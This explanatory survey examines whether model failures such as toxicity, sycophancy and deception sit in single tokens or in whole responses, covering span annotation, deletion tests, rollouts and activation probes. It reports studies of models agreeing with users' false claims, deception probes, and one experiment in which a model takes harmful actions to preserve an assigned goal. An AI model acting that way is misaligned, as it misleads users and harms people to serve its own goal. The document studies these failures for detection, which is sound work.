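# Whether unwanted model behaviours sit in particular words or in whole responses

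## What it means for a failure to sit in a word or in a whole response

A language model produces its response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Some responses insult someone, repeat a user's false belief back to them, or contain code that breaks on an input nobody tried. Developers reduce such failures by scoring responses during training and by running classifiers that screen text. They have to apply every such method to some unit, whether a token, a sentence or the whole response, and which unit suits the method depends on where in the text the failure lies. This is easy to identify for a slur but harder for most other failures, partly because the question of where a failure lies has more than one meaning.

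Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. A user writes "I believe 18 - 12 = 5" and asks what the model believes. The model replies that it thinks 18 - 12 = 5. Anyone marking the error would mark the final "5", since changing it to "6" makes the reply correct. But "5" is wrong only because of the question. It would be the right answer to 18 - 13, and no list of forbidden words would contain it.

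The reply does not even settle which failure has occurred. Vennemeyer and colleagues label the four combinations of claim and answer like this:

| User's claim | Model's answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | sycophantic agreement |
| 6 | 5 | incorrect disagreement |
| 5 | 6 | correct disagreement |
| 6 | 6 | genuine agreement |

The top two rows contain identical replies, but in one the model gave in to a mistaken user, and in the other it just got a sum wrong.

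### Three questions

Asking where a failure sits can mean three things. The first is whether someone who saw only the response's vocabulary, without context, could tell that it was bad. With the "5", they could not. The second is whether a reader who has the context can mark a span, a short continuous stretch of text, as the bad part, as they can with the "5". The third is at what point in the writing of the response the unwanted outcome became much more likely. This is the commitment point, and it may not be the place a reader would mark.

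Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the distance between the two in a deliberately simple setting. They asked a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and required a five-line response with the verdict on the last line. At every token before the verdict they computed how probable the model would find each answer if it had to continue with one there and then, and took the difference of the logarithms:

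δ = log P(yes | text so far) − log P(no | text so far)

The model counts as committed from the earliest position at which its eventual answer leads by at least 2 on this scale (about 88% against 12%) and never loses the lead afterwards. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, depending on the version of the task. In the version with the most mistakes, the model committed to the wrong answer about 19 tokens before the verdict in eight responses, so the measure tracks the model's eventual answer, whether or not it is correct. It can be used only once the final answer is known, and only where the possible answers form a short list.

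When a model reasons for longer, the step that causes an error can be further from the answer where the error appears. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) sampled many continuations from each sentence boundary in a model's reasoning and looked for sentences that made the model more likely to give a user's wrong answer. In an 8-billion-parameter model, those sentences clustered 5–15% of the way through the reasoning. A reviewer who marked only the final answer would have found the error but not the step that led to it.

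### A plain formal version

Let x be the prompt and y the response, and let h(x, y) equal 1 if the response is bad and 0 otherwise. Four terms describe how h can behave.

A failure is lexical if h depends only on whether some token of y is on a fixed list, so neither the prompt nor the word order matters. Few failures are lexical in this strict sense. Even flattery, which looks like a matter of vocabulary, is not quite lexical. Vennemeyer and colleagues count "terribly effective" as praise and "perfectly adequate" as neutral, and they note that praise for being able to subtract is absurd when given to a mathematics professor but might be sincere when given to a five-year-old.

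A failure is localized if replacing one short span of the response y changes h from 1 (failure) to 0 (no failure). The exact length limit is a convention, but the span should be a small part of the response. The test has to start from a bad response and check whether the replacement fixes it, because changing one word can ruin almost any good response.

If no such replacement works, the failure lies in the response as a whole. For example, a summary of a drug trial might have six sentences on the benefits and half a sentence on the deaths. Each statement could be true, and rewriting any one of them would barely change the balance.

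A failure is relational if h depends on something beyond the response. This can be the user's claim or a further argument z, in which case h(x, y) becomes h(x, y, z). The argument z may hold the facts, a specification, or the model's beliefs. A simple test is whether the same response can be bad in one situation and acceptable in another.

Labelling a reply as sycophantic agreement requires information from outside the reply. Vennemeyer and colleagues require the model's answer to match a false claim by the user, and they count a case only if the model demonstrably knows the truth. When they ask the question neutrally, the true answer must be at least 2.7 times as probable as its nearest rival and must appear in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies. The label therefore depends on the prompt, on arithmetic and on the model's behaviour in a different conversation. Less precise definitions also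 depend on more than the reply. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user expresses a belief or preference, the response moves towards it, and the movement compromises epistemic integrity, so warmth or agreement alone does not qualify.

Changing one token still flips the label, so the "5" is both localized and relational, two terms that answer different questions. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found the same combination when they trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on replies of this kind. They call the label "relational, not lexical" because 29% of their non-sycophantic examples also agree with the user, who in those cases is right. But sycophantic and candid replies differed at the end, usually in the last content word. The template their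 replies follow more or less guarantees this, and in a natural conversation the model could give in over several sentences.

Vennemeyer and colleagues describe sycophancy and deception as properties of the entire response. Their evidence also comes from probes. On arithmetic, a probe at the end of the reply reached an AUROC of 0.97, while one two tokens earlier reached only 0.68. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad example above a random good one; 0.5 is guessing.) This probably conflicts less than it seems to with the idea that a failure can sit in a single token, because a model's activations at any position reflect only the text up to that position. A probe at the end can therefore draw on both the claim and the finished answer, while one placed before the answer cannot.

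Some relational failures cannot be marked anywhere in the response. One test set that Bajwa and Poesio used contains 27 scenarios, each in an honest and a deceptive version. The two versions have byte-for-byte identical questions and answers, and differ only in the situation described in the instructions before the conversation. Their example of a holistic label is whether a conversation is high-stakes, which is not a failure. On real conversations, probes that used every token reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.69 for probes that used only the last token.

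Researchers have studied mathematically whether changing "a few tokens" can flip a label. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) starts with strings of bits, where a label's sensitivity is the number of bits that would each flip it if changed alone. If the label is whether the number of ones is odd or even, changing any bit flips it. For language, the paper considers changes to blocks of words instead. Replacing all three adjectives in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" can make the review negative, but replacing only one seldom does, because the words likely to fit beside the other two are also positive. This is a good reason to define localization by spans rather than single tokens.

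Hahn and colleagues also prove a limit on simple classifiers that compute features of windows of w words, average them over the text and pass the average through a smooth function. The block sensitivity of such a classifier, roughly the number of separate blocks that can each flip its output, is at most 2L²C²w² however long the text is, where C bounds the size of the features and L the steepness of the function. Classifiers built on counts of words or word pairs fall under this bound, with w equal to 1 or 2. They work well when evidence accumulates word by word, but badly when many different small changes could each reverse the label, as in a computer program. A bug may be confined to one character, yet word counts give almost no hint of it.

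### Omissions

The test for a localized failure allowed only replacements because an omission has no location in the text. Suppose a response about a medicine leaves out a dangerous interaction. Adding one sentence would fix it, but no existing span is wrong, and the new sentence could go in many places. The interaction also counts as missing only by comparison with what the response should contain.

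Annotators can't highlight words that are missing, so annotation schemes have needed other ways to record omissions. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) asked annotators to highlight mistakes in machine translations, and added a special tag for omissions because the omitted words appear only in the source. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) uses grammar-correction data in which a missing word is marked as a span of length zero, placed between the two words where it belongs. A missing fact has no such fixed place in a response, and *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) let annotators apply the label "incomplete information" only to the whole response. The annotators then marked the missing information in the source passages.

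Automated judges seem to struggle for the same reason. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) had language models score pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note scored lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission, where chance is 50%. The judges improved when they first had to list the facts established in the consultation and then check the note for each one, which replaces a search for an absence with searches for particular facts. The better of two such methods still caught only 37% of notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 6%.

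Omissions are hard to detect partly because a checker has to read everything before saying that a fact is missing. Of the facts in the clean notes, 32% appeared in more than one place, and 44% of attempts to fully remove a fact failed verification, often because the fact survived elsewhere. The models may also be part of the difficulty, since Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which reviewing physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Earlier evidence for this comes from *AbsenceBench*, in which Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models of that time both the original and the edited version of a document. The models found inserted lines easily but were much worse at finding deleted ones, and a visible placeholder at each gap raised their scores by 36% on average. Fu and colleagues suspect the attention mechanism, which relates each token to others, because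 a gap contains no token to attend to. The scores are now out of date, but the placeholder result fits the clinical finding that an omission is easier to find when it is given a location.

### Five failures and three units of judgement

Five failures differ enough in these respects to be worth taking one by one.

- Toxicity is insulting, hateful or threatening language.
- Sycophancy, in the common definition that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) repeats, is a tendency to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones.
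- Deception is an attempt to make someone believe what the model itself represents as false.
- Unfaithful reasoning is a written explanation that does not reflect how the model reached its answer.
- A subtle code bug is a mistake in a program that runs and looks right but does the wrong thing on some inputs.

Where each failure sits matters because the usual remedies are already designed to act on a particular unit of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes training from human feedback in three steps. Developers train a model to follow requests, collect people's preferences between responses, and then adjust the model so that its responses get better scores from a reward model, a second model that has learned from those preferences to rate responses. Wu and colleagues explain that, in the standard arrangement, the reward model gives the whole response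 one score and assigns it to the last token. If a long answer contains one false sentence, the score doesn't show which sentence is false.

Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a solution, not only on its outcome. This assumes that an error is in a particular step, which is reasonable for a slip in algebra. It is less reasonable for an argument that leaves out half the evidence, because every step in it may be sound.

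A guard classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, so that a system can block the unsafe ones. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), most open guards at that time judged a response only once it was complete. The report introduces a streaming guard that labels each token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial as it appears. For a slur, that is early enough to stop the response. To catch the "5", a guard would need the user's claim and the arithmetic as well as the token. To catch an omission, it would have to wait until the response ended, because the missing sentence could still appear before then.

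## How researchers measure where a behaviour sits

Choosing between a token-level reward, a check on each step and a guard that runs on the finished response requires evidence about where a failure lies. Researchers get this evidence in five main ways: they ask people to mark the bad text, delete parts of a response and rescore the rest, sample new continuations from different points, train classifiers on word counts alone, or compare probes applied to different tokens. The results can differ because, for example, a classifier may rely on different text from what readers would mark.

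### Span annotation

The most direct method is to have several people highlight the text that makes a response bad. If they highlight the same text, the failure is probably localized. The percentage of tokens they agree on overstates how well their highlights match, because most tokens in a response are innocuous. Two annotators who each highlight a random 10% of the tokens will agree on about 82% of them, because both will highlight about 1% and both will leave about 81% unmarked.

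Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the share of tokens on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two annotators agree on 91% of tokens and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Kappa is a better guide than the 91%, because only 55% of the text each annotator highlights is also highlighted by the other.

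Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. With D_o for the observed disagreement and D_e for the disagreement expected by chance,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

In the example this is 1 − 0.09/0.18, which is again 0.5. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped some items. Researchers can also choose how to score a disagreement, for example by treating two highlights that half overlap as half a disagreement or as a complete one. The same highlights can produce different alphas under different scoring rules, so an alpha for spans means little unless the rule is given.

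People can agree fairly well on which parts of a text support a label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets in which annotators had marked this evidence, such as the passages that make a film review negative. On the six datasets with repeated annotations, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. Some of these figures are inflated because they compare each annotator with a majority that includes that annotator's own vote. Most of the datasets also use whole sentences as the unit. In the film reviews, where annotators could mark any span, they agreed on the core of the evidence much more than on its edges. Individuals found 99% of the text that the majority had marked, but 31% of what they marked lay outside it.

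Unmarked text may also contain evidence for the label. Some of the original annotators marked only enough text to justify the label, so DeYoung and colleagues had to collect exhaustive annotations for several of the datasets.

A more basic problem arises when the protocol requires a span even if the behaviour does not sit in any particular words. *CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes a model's behaviour by rescaling individual neurons, and it needs a target span in every toxic response. The annotator, a language model called GPT-5.6-sol, received a fixed label for each response and had to return exactly one non-empty, continuous span from it. If the response contained no isolated toxic expression, the annotator was instructed to pick a meaningful fragment of the context, which in a short response could be the whole text.

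That rule suits the method, which lowers the probability of particular tokens, but it also means that a later count would find a span in every toxic response. The annotator also had to record whether each span was a toxic cue or only a contextual fragment, and the share of contextual fragments would be better evidence of where toxicity lies than the spans themselves. Wu, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a single span may not fully capture hallucination and other complex behaviours.

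### Removing text and rescoring the rest

Highlights show what people hold responsible for a label. A classifier may have reached the same label from different text. DeYoung and colleagues call a marked span plausible if people agree with it and faithful if the classifier actually relied on it, and they propose two tests of faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its original label when it reads the text x, and let r be the marked part:

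comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If r contains all the evidence, comprehensiveness is high, because the classifier's confidence drops without r. Sufficiency is then close to 0, because r alone produces nearly the same score as the full input. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower value means r is closer to being sufficient.

The most plausible spans are not always the most faithful. On the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues ranked tokens by the attention weights inside a classifier, and separately by LIME, which perturbs the text many times and fits a simple model to the results. The attention ranking matched the human highlights better (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match), but deleting LIME's top tokens lowered the classifier's confidence more (by 0.19 on average, against 0.13 for attention's top tokens). Deletion produces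 odd text that can lower confidence by itself, so they also deleted random tokens for comparison, which lowered confidence by 0.06.

Deleting one piece at a time can still understate or overstate how much each piece contributes. Suppose a reply contains two insults, either of which is enough for a harm score of 1. Removing one leaves the score at 1, so each insult appears to contribute nothing. The opposite happens with a public post in which one clause mentions that the owners of a house are away until Sunday and another that their spare key is under a flowerpot. Each clause alone is harmless and scores 0, but together they could enable a burglary and score 1. Removing either one brings the score to 0, so each appears to contribute the full 1, and the contributions add up to 2.

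Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a score so that the parts always add up to the total. The calculation adds the pieces one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each piece adds when it arrives. For two pieces A and B, with v for the score of a text that contains only the pieces named,

share of A = ½ [v(A) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

For an insult this is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. For a clause in the post it is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½.

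| | Two insults | Two clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the full text | 1 | 1 |
| Score of either piece alone | 1 | 0 |
| Drop on removing either piece | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley share of each piece | ½ | ½ |

The totals are now right, but the Shapley shares are identical for two problems that need different remedies. A filter that checks each sentence separately will catch the insults but miss the clauses. The two ERASER tests do distinguish the two problems, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both 0 for a single insult and both 1 for a single clause. Shapley values also require a lot of computation. A 20-sentence response has about a million subsets, so in practice researchers sample some of the orders.

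These cases also show a limit of defining a localized failure as one that a single short replacement can fix. The post's failure counts as localized because replacing one clause fixes it, but there are two equally good places to make that replacement. If the insults in the reply are far apart, its failure doesn't count as localized because no single short replacement removes both, even though a word list would catch them.

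Even a perfect attribution explains only the classifier's score. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. One probe flagged a message from someone who had gone through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, but rated it low-stakes without the word "emergency". A removal test would correctly attribute the score to that word, but would not show what makes a situation high-stakes.

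### Counterfactual rollouts

Neither highlighting nor deletion shows when the model committed to an outcome. To find out, researchers cut a response off at some point, have the model continue it many times, and see how often each outcome follows. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed this method for single sentences in a model's reasoning. Duszenko used a simple version of it for sycophancy, in which the importance of sentence k is a difference between two rates:

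Imp(s_k) = (share of correct answers when sampling starts just before s_k) − (share of correct answers when it starts just after s_k)

If 18 of 20 continuations that start just before a sentence are correct, but only 6 of 20 that start just after it are, the sentence's importance is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A large positive value means the sentence made an error more likely.

An estimate from 20 continuations is noisy. If a sentence makes no difference and the true rate is 50% at both points, two batches of 20 will still differ by at least 0.1 about 64% of the time, and by at least 0.5 about 0.2% of the time. Duszenko mainly used the threshold of 0.5 but also reported results down to 0.1, where 45% of all sentences from one model counted as important. Larger samples take a lot of compute, since even 20 continuations per sentence means about 1,000 for a 50-sentence response.

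The method can also underrate a sentence that the model was likely to write anyway. Suppose the answer is correct 30% of the time after the original sentence and 90% of the time after one with a different meaning, but the model writes an equivalent of the original in 80% of fresh samples. The rate before the sentence is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42, so the measured importance is only 0.12. *Thought Anchors* therefore keeps only the continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original, and compares the final answers they lead to. By this measure, sentences that state a plan or express uncertainty, for example by backtracking, mattered more than those that recall a fact or do a calculation. In the example above, however, the filter would leave about four usable continuations out of 20.

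A further difficulty is that a model may write a different sentence and then return to the original idea a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (2025) calls this resilience. Its corrected measure uses only continuations in which the content never reappears:

importance++ = D_KL [ answers when the content is absent throughout ‖ answers with the original sentence ]

Here D_KL measures how far one distribution of answers is from another, and is 0 if they are the same. The correction has a drawback, because continuations that never return to an obvious idea may be unusual in other ways too.

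An alternative that takes less compute is to make the model answer immediately at each point, as Zhang and colleagues did in the even-or-odd task. *Thought Anchors* explains that a model may reliably produce a crucial sentence late in its reasoning. If forced to answer before that sentence, the model does badly, even though its eventual answer is already nearly certain. Forced answers would then make the model seem to commit later than it did.

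Researchers can also write a choice into the response themselves. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, did this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 252 conflicts built from 14 goals and 18 harms. In each, the model could either do something harmful to preserve its goal or refuse and lose the goal. The model first answered with a single token, A or B. The researchers then inserted one of the two tokens as its answer, told the model to act, and recorded which of two tools it called.

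Inserting the choice token lets researchers study choices that the model would almost never make by itself. The model took the harmful action with an estimated probability of .981 after an inserted harmful choice and .034 after an inserted refusal. These two probabilities were nearly enough to predict behaviour across all the conflicts. If w is the probability that the model chooses harm, the probability of a harmful action is about .034 + .947w. Letting the two probabilities vary between conflicts barely improved the predictions.

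This is about as close as a behaviour can come to sitting in one token, but the experiment was designed to produce such a token. The model's choice was explicit, and it then only had to call the matching tool. Jaipersaud and Creager limit the finding to this setup, and their other tests show why. They put 94 of the conflicts into a simulated mailbox where the model could act over several turns. When the prompt stated the facts and the harmful option, 45% of runs ended in harm. When the model had to find the facts and work out the option itself, only 3% ended in harm, and 84% ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal. Inserting a token also shows only the effects of a choice, not what earlier led the model to prefer A or B.

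### Word-count baselines

A word-count baseline is a deliberately weak classifier that uses the words in a text but not their order. Researchers usually weight the counts by TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's frequency in the text by the logarithm of its rarity across all texts, so common words like "the" get very little weight. They fit a standard classifier to the weighted counts. If it does well, the words alone are enough to predict the label, at least in that dataset.

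McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write their training examples, but their first attempts relied too much on particular words. They then had the model write pairs of situations before writing the messages, and they removed examples dominated by telltale words. A word-count classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data. Its strongest signs of high stakes included "crisis" and "emergency", and its signs of low stakes included "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers". "Whiskers" is presumably on the list because GPT-4o's stories about pets tended to be harmless.

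On six outside datasets, including real conversations and medical notes, the best word-count classifier performed far worse than an attention probe, which had an average AUROC of about 0.92. The vocabulary of these datasets differed much more from that of the training data (KL divergence of 0.82 to 2.50) than the vocabulary of held-out synthetic examples did (0.02). The 88.9% result therefore largely reflected how GPT-4o writes such scenarios. Anyone who had tested only on the synthetic data could have concluded that high stakes are almost entirely a matter of word choice.

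A low score can also mislead. In the test set where the researchers made the honest and deceptive answers identical, a word count of the answers must score exactly 0.5. The test therefore cannot show whether deceptive answers in ordinary use have a recognizable vocabulary.

A probe may outperform a word count because its activations reflect the whole preceding conversation in order, while a word count discards the order. Researchers often take the gap as a sign that the probe has found something the text does not reveal, but a careful reader of the same conversation might do as well as the probe. Duszenko found that the probe was ahead by 15 percentage points on one of four models, while the word count was ahead by 9 on another. Even the 15-point lead could come from information in the text that the word count missed. To show that the information is only inside the model, a probe would need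 to beat a strong text classifier, not just a weak one.

### Pooling comparisons

A probe can produce a score at every token, and a pooling rule turns these into one score for the text. If θ is the direction that the probe has learned and a_s is the model's activation at token s, the common rules are:

| Rule | Score for a text of S tokens |
|---|---|
| Last token | θ·a_S |
| Mean | (1/S) Σ θ·a_s |
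| Maximum | the largest θ·a_s |
| Attention | a weighted average, with weights the probe learns |

In principle, comparing these rules shows how the evidence is spread across a response. The maximum should work well if one word is decisive, and the mean should work well if the evidence builds up over many words.

McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules on a 70-billion-parameter model. Attention, the mean and a related rule that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens were best overall, and the last token was consistently poor. They say this is because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. On one set of doctor-patient conversations, however, the maximum came close to the best rules, perhaps because specific words were decisive there. The preferred rule changed with the dataset even though the behaviour was the same.

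Bajwa and Poesio ran a similar comparison for three behaviours in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested two kinds of probe, each with last-token and mean pooling. A difference-of-means probe uses the direction from the average activation of the negative examples to that of the positive ones, while logistic regression fits a boundary between the two groups. They also tested a probe with learned attention.

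The training data differed by behaviour. For deception, the model read unfinished true statements after an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. For high stakes, it read a sample of the messages that GPT-4o had written for the earlier study. For sycophancy, it read replies to professors who had stated a belief. The probes then faced data from elsewhere, with these AUROCs:

| Test set | Last, means | Last, logistic | Mean, means | Mean, logistic | Attention |
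|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, identical answers | .959 | .818 | .992 | .974 | .989 |
| Deception, role-play | .669 | .554 | .654 | .706 | .657 |
| High stakes, real conversations | .687 | .686 | .737 | .774 | .755 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | .879 | .847 | .802 | .825 | .861 |

As with the larger model, last-token probes did worst on high stakes. For sycophancy, both last-token probes beat the mean-pooled ones, and the attention probe scored between the two last-token probes. No probe was clearly best on deception. On the role-play set, the two last-token probes' scores differed by more than .11, while the best mean-pooled probe beat the best last-token probe by less than .04. A study that tested only one kind of probe could have drawn a firm conclusion about pooling that did not hold for the other kind.

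Bajwa and Poesio attribute the sycophancy result to the template of the replies. The replies differ mainly in the final answer, so averaging over tokens dilutes the difference. In an 11-token arithmetic reply, averaging shrinks a difference in one token to an eleventh of its size. The attention probe could learn to avoid this dilution, and in one example it put 0.38 of its weight on the answer word.

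The choice of tokens to pool also matters. In the high-stakes data, formatting markers made up 53% of the tokens in a training example, so the researchers left them out of the average.

The sycophancy probes may also be detecting agreement rather than sycophancy, a possibility Bajwa and Poesio did not check. If genuine agreements are as common among the non-sycophantic replies in the arithmetic test as in the training data (29%), a probe that detected only agreement would rank 71% of pairs correctly and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. The actual probes scored between 0.80 and 0.88 on that test. The best probe reached 0.976 on held-out examples from the training domains, more than detecting agreement alone could achieve, so the probes probably learn something about the truth of the claim. It is unclear how much of that carries over to arithmetic.

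A good detector does not necessarily show where a behaviour arises, either. When Bajwa and Poesio added the probes' directions back into the model to change its behaviour, the most effective layers for high stakes and sycophancy were 6 to 10 of 32, whereas detection was best at layers 20 and 19 respectively. They did not test the last-token directions this way, including the one that detected sycophancy best.

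The scores depend on more than the behaviour. On the real conversations, the attention probe scored .755, while McKenzie and colleagues had reported about .95 with the larger model. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that scale explains the gap. Scale probably doesn't explain all of it, because McKenzie and colleagues also trained an attention probe on Llama-3.1-8B, and it averaged .887 across the six outside datasets. Differences in training data and set-up seem likely to matter too.

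The last-token result for sycophancy therefore mostly reflects the template. If sycophancy built up over a longer reply, the mean might work better than the last token. Tests on arithmetic alone could not show this, because the arithmetic replies follow the same template as the training data. Since a method can measure features of the dataset instead of the behaviour, a claim about where a behaviour sits needs support from data in which the format changes and the behaviour stays the same.

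## Toxicity

Toxicity seems the most likely of the five failures to sit in particular words, because a slur or an insult looks offensive wherever it appears. Researchers have tested this by asking people to mark the toxic words in thousands of online comments. When people agreed, it was usually on a single word, but for many toxic comments they agreed on none.

### What people mark

In *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) built the ToxicSpans dataset from comments on news sites. They started with about 30,000 posts that at least half of the original raters had called toxic, picked about 11,000 at random and gave each to three new raters. The raters highlighted anything rude or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. If they thought a post was not toxic, or that all of it was, they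 ticked a box and highlighted nothing. A character counted as toxic if at least two of the three had highlighted it.

The agreed spans average 7 characters, in posts that average 208. Most posts with a span have only one, and in the vast majority the marked text makes up less than a fifth of the post. In one example, the commenter wonders whether someone thinks most other commenters are idiots, and the span is just "idiots".

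About 5,000 of the posts have no agreed span, and Pavlopoulos and colleagues give two reasons. If three raters each highlight a different phrase, no character gets the two votes needed for a majority. The toxicity can also come from the message as a whole. For example, one post complains that Portlanders keep moving to California and ruining the culture, though no single word in it is an insult.

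The majority rule also hides disagreement about whether a post is toxic at all. If two of the three raters think it is not, no span in it can get two votes. This may be common, because in a sample of 87 posts with five raters each, a majority called only 51 toxic. The other 36 are 41% of the sample, close to the 45% of posts without a span in the full dataset. Many of those 5,000 posts could therefore be ones the new raters found acceptable, so their number is a poor estimate of how often toxicity lies in the whole message.

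In the same sample, raters who agreed that a post was toxic also tended to agree on where the toxicity was. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, averaged 0.65 on the 31 posts that all five raters called toxic, 0.55 on the 51 that a majority did, and 0.48 on all 87. The average for the 56 posts not unanimously called toxic was therefore about 0.39.

For an earlier competition, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021, *SemEval-2021 Task 5*) annotated 10,629 posts from the same pool of 30,000 and invited teams to predict the spans. Far fewer of these posts lack a span. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023) gives a rate of 6.1%, but only for the training posts. The rate is 19.7% for the test posts and works out at about 9% for the whole set.

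Since the posts came from the same pool, the difference from 45% probably comes from the annotation. The competition's instructions told raters that a majority had already judged the comments toxic and asked which parts were responsible, which encourages them to mark something. The number of raters also varied from two to seven per post. The training posts averaged 1.39 spans of 13 characters, compared with 0.58 spans of 7 characters in ToxicSpans. Even then, some obvious insults had no agreed span, including the one in the test comment "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove".

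A more recent dataset gives a better estimate, because its annotators decided whether each text was toxic before they marked spans. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) describes how students annotated 11,498 texts from five earlier datasets, including ToxicSpans. For each of the roughly 5,500 toxic texts, the students marked either individual words or the whole sentence, and they chose the whole sentence in 33% of cases. Agreement on the spans was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55 with partial credit for overlap.

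The 33% still depends on the choice of texts and the format. One of the five sources is ToxiGen, a set of statements GPT-3 wrote about minority groups, many of which are hateful but contain no slurs. A dataset with more ordinary insults would probably give a lower percentage. The format also barely allowed for toxicity that lies in a phrase or clause.

### What a word list can find

If toxicity sat in particular words, a list of toxic words should find the marked text about as well as a model that reads the whole post. Both datasets allow this comparison. The scores below are character-level F1, which combines precision (the share of a detector's marked text that is toxic) with recall (the share of the toxic text that it marks). On a post without a span, a detector scores 100 if it marks nothing and 0 otherwise. The first row is calculated from the share of such posts.

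| Method | ToxicSpans | SemEval test posts |
|---|---|---|
| Mark nothing | about 45 | about 20 |
| Any word seen in a training span | 41.0 | 41.6 |
| Best word list | – | 65.0 |
| Best method trained on whole-post labels | 57.7 | 59.9 |
| Best method trained on spans | 63.0 | 70.8 |

On ToxicSpans, the word lookup scored 22 points below SpanBERT, a language model that labels each word using the words around it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues conclude that toxic spans depend on context, which a word list ignores. But this lookup is a weak test of word lists, since it scored lower than a detector that marks nothing. It marks every word that appeared in a training span, so a single span such as "piece of crap" would put "of" on the list.

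The competition included a better word list, limited to words that appear often inside toxic spans and not outside them. It scored 65.0, less than 6 points behind the winning system, and had higher precision. Choosing the words more carefully closed about four-fifths of the gap between the simple lookup and the winner, without using context. This worked because the same insults recur. Most spans in the training posts are single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" each occur hundreds of times. Longer spans are rarer, depend more on context, and were harder to detect. The systems also did very badly on posts without a toxic span, where many marked something anyway.

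Classifiers trained without labelled spans also pick out many of the same words. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained a BiLSTM, an older type of neural network, only to separate toxic posts from other posts, and then marked the words with the highest attention weights. This scored 57.7, close to the 58.9 of a BiLSTM trained on the spans. BERT, a stronger language model, was better at recognizing toxic posts (an AUROC of 0.961 against 0.909), but its attention weights were worse at finding the spans (49.1).

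These results come from training and test posts with the same origin. Schouten and colleagues also tested detectors on a different source, using the SemEval posts and HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab. The scores are for toxic posts only:

| Method | HateXplain, same source | HateXplain, trained on SemEval | SemEval, same source | SemEval, trained on HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
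| BERT trained on spans | 74.9 | 42.7 | 64.4 | 25.7 |
| Word list built from training spans | 64.7 | 24.6 | 59.8 | 13.6 |
| Best ready-made word list | 47.4 | 47.4 | 46.1 | 46.1 |

The ready-made lists needed no training, so a change of source could not hurt them, and they beat BERT on unfamiliar posts. But the lists built from one dataset did worst on the other, so the words that people mark as toxic differ a lot between datasets. Some of that difference may come from the instructions, because HateXplain's annotators highlighted whatever justified their label, which can include the name of the group under attack. Some is also noise, since the researchers doubted the human label in 41% of the HateXplain errors they sampled and 24% of the SemEval errors.

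Detectors can do very well at the simpler task of telling whether a text is toxic. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) report an AUROC of 0.976 for a probe on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Vocabulary alone might be enough to reach that score, because the toxic and harmless texts in the dataset may use different words, as the high-stakes and low-stakes messages written by GPT-4o did.

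### Toxicity without toxic words

Word lists miss implicitly toxic comments. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) distinguishes two kinds, those in which people plainly assert something harmful without using toxic words and those in which they say one thing and imply another. For such cases, two earlier datasets, Social Bias Frames and the Implicit Hate Corpus, had annotators write out the implied statement, which records the harmful meaning but doesn't tie it to particular words in the comment.

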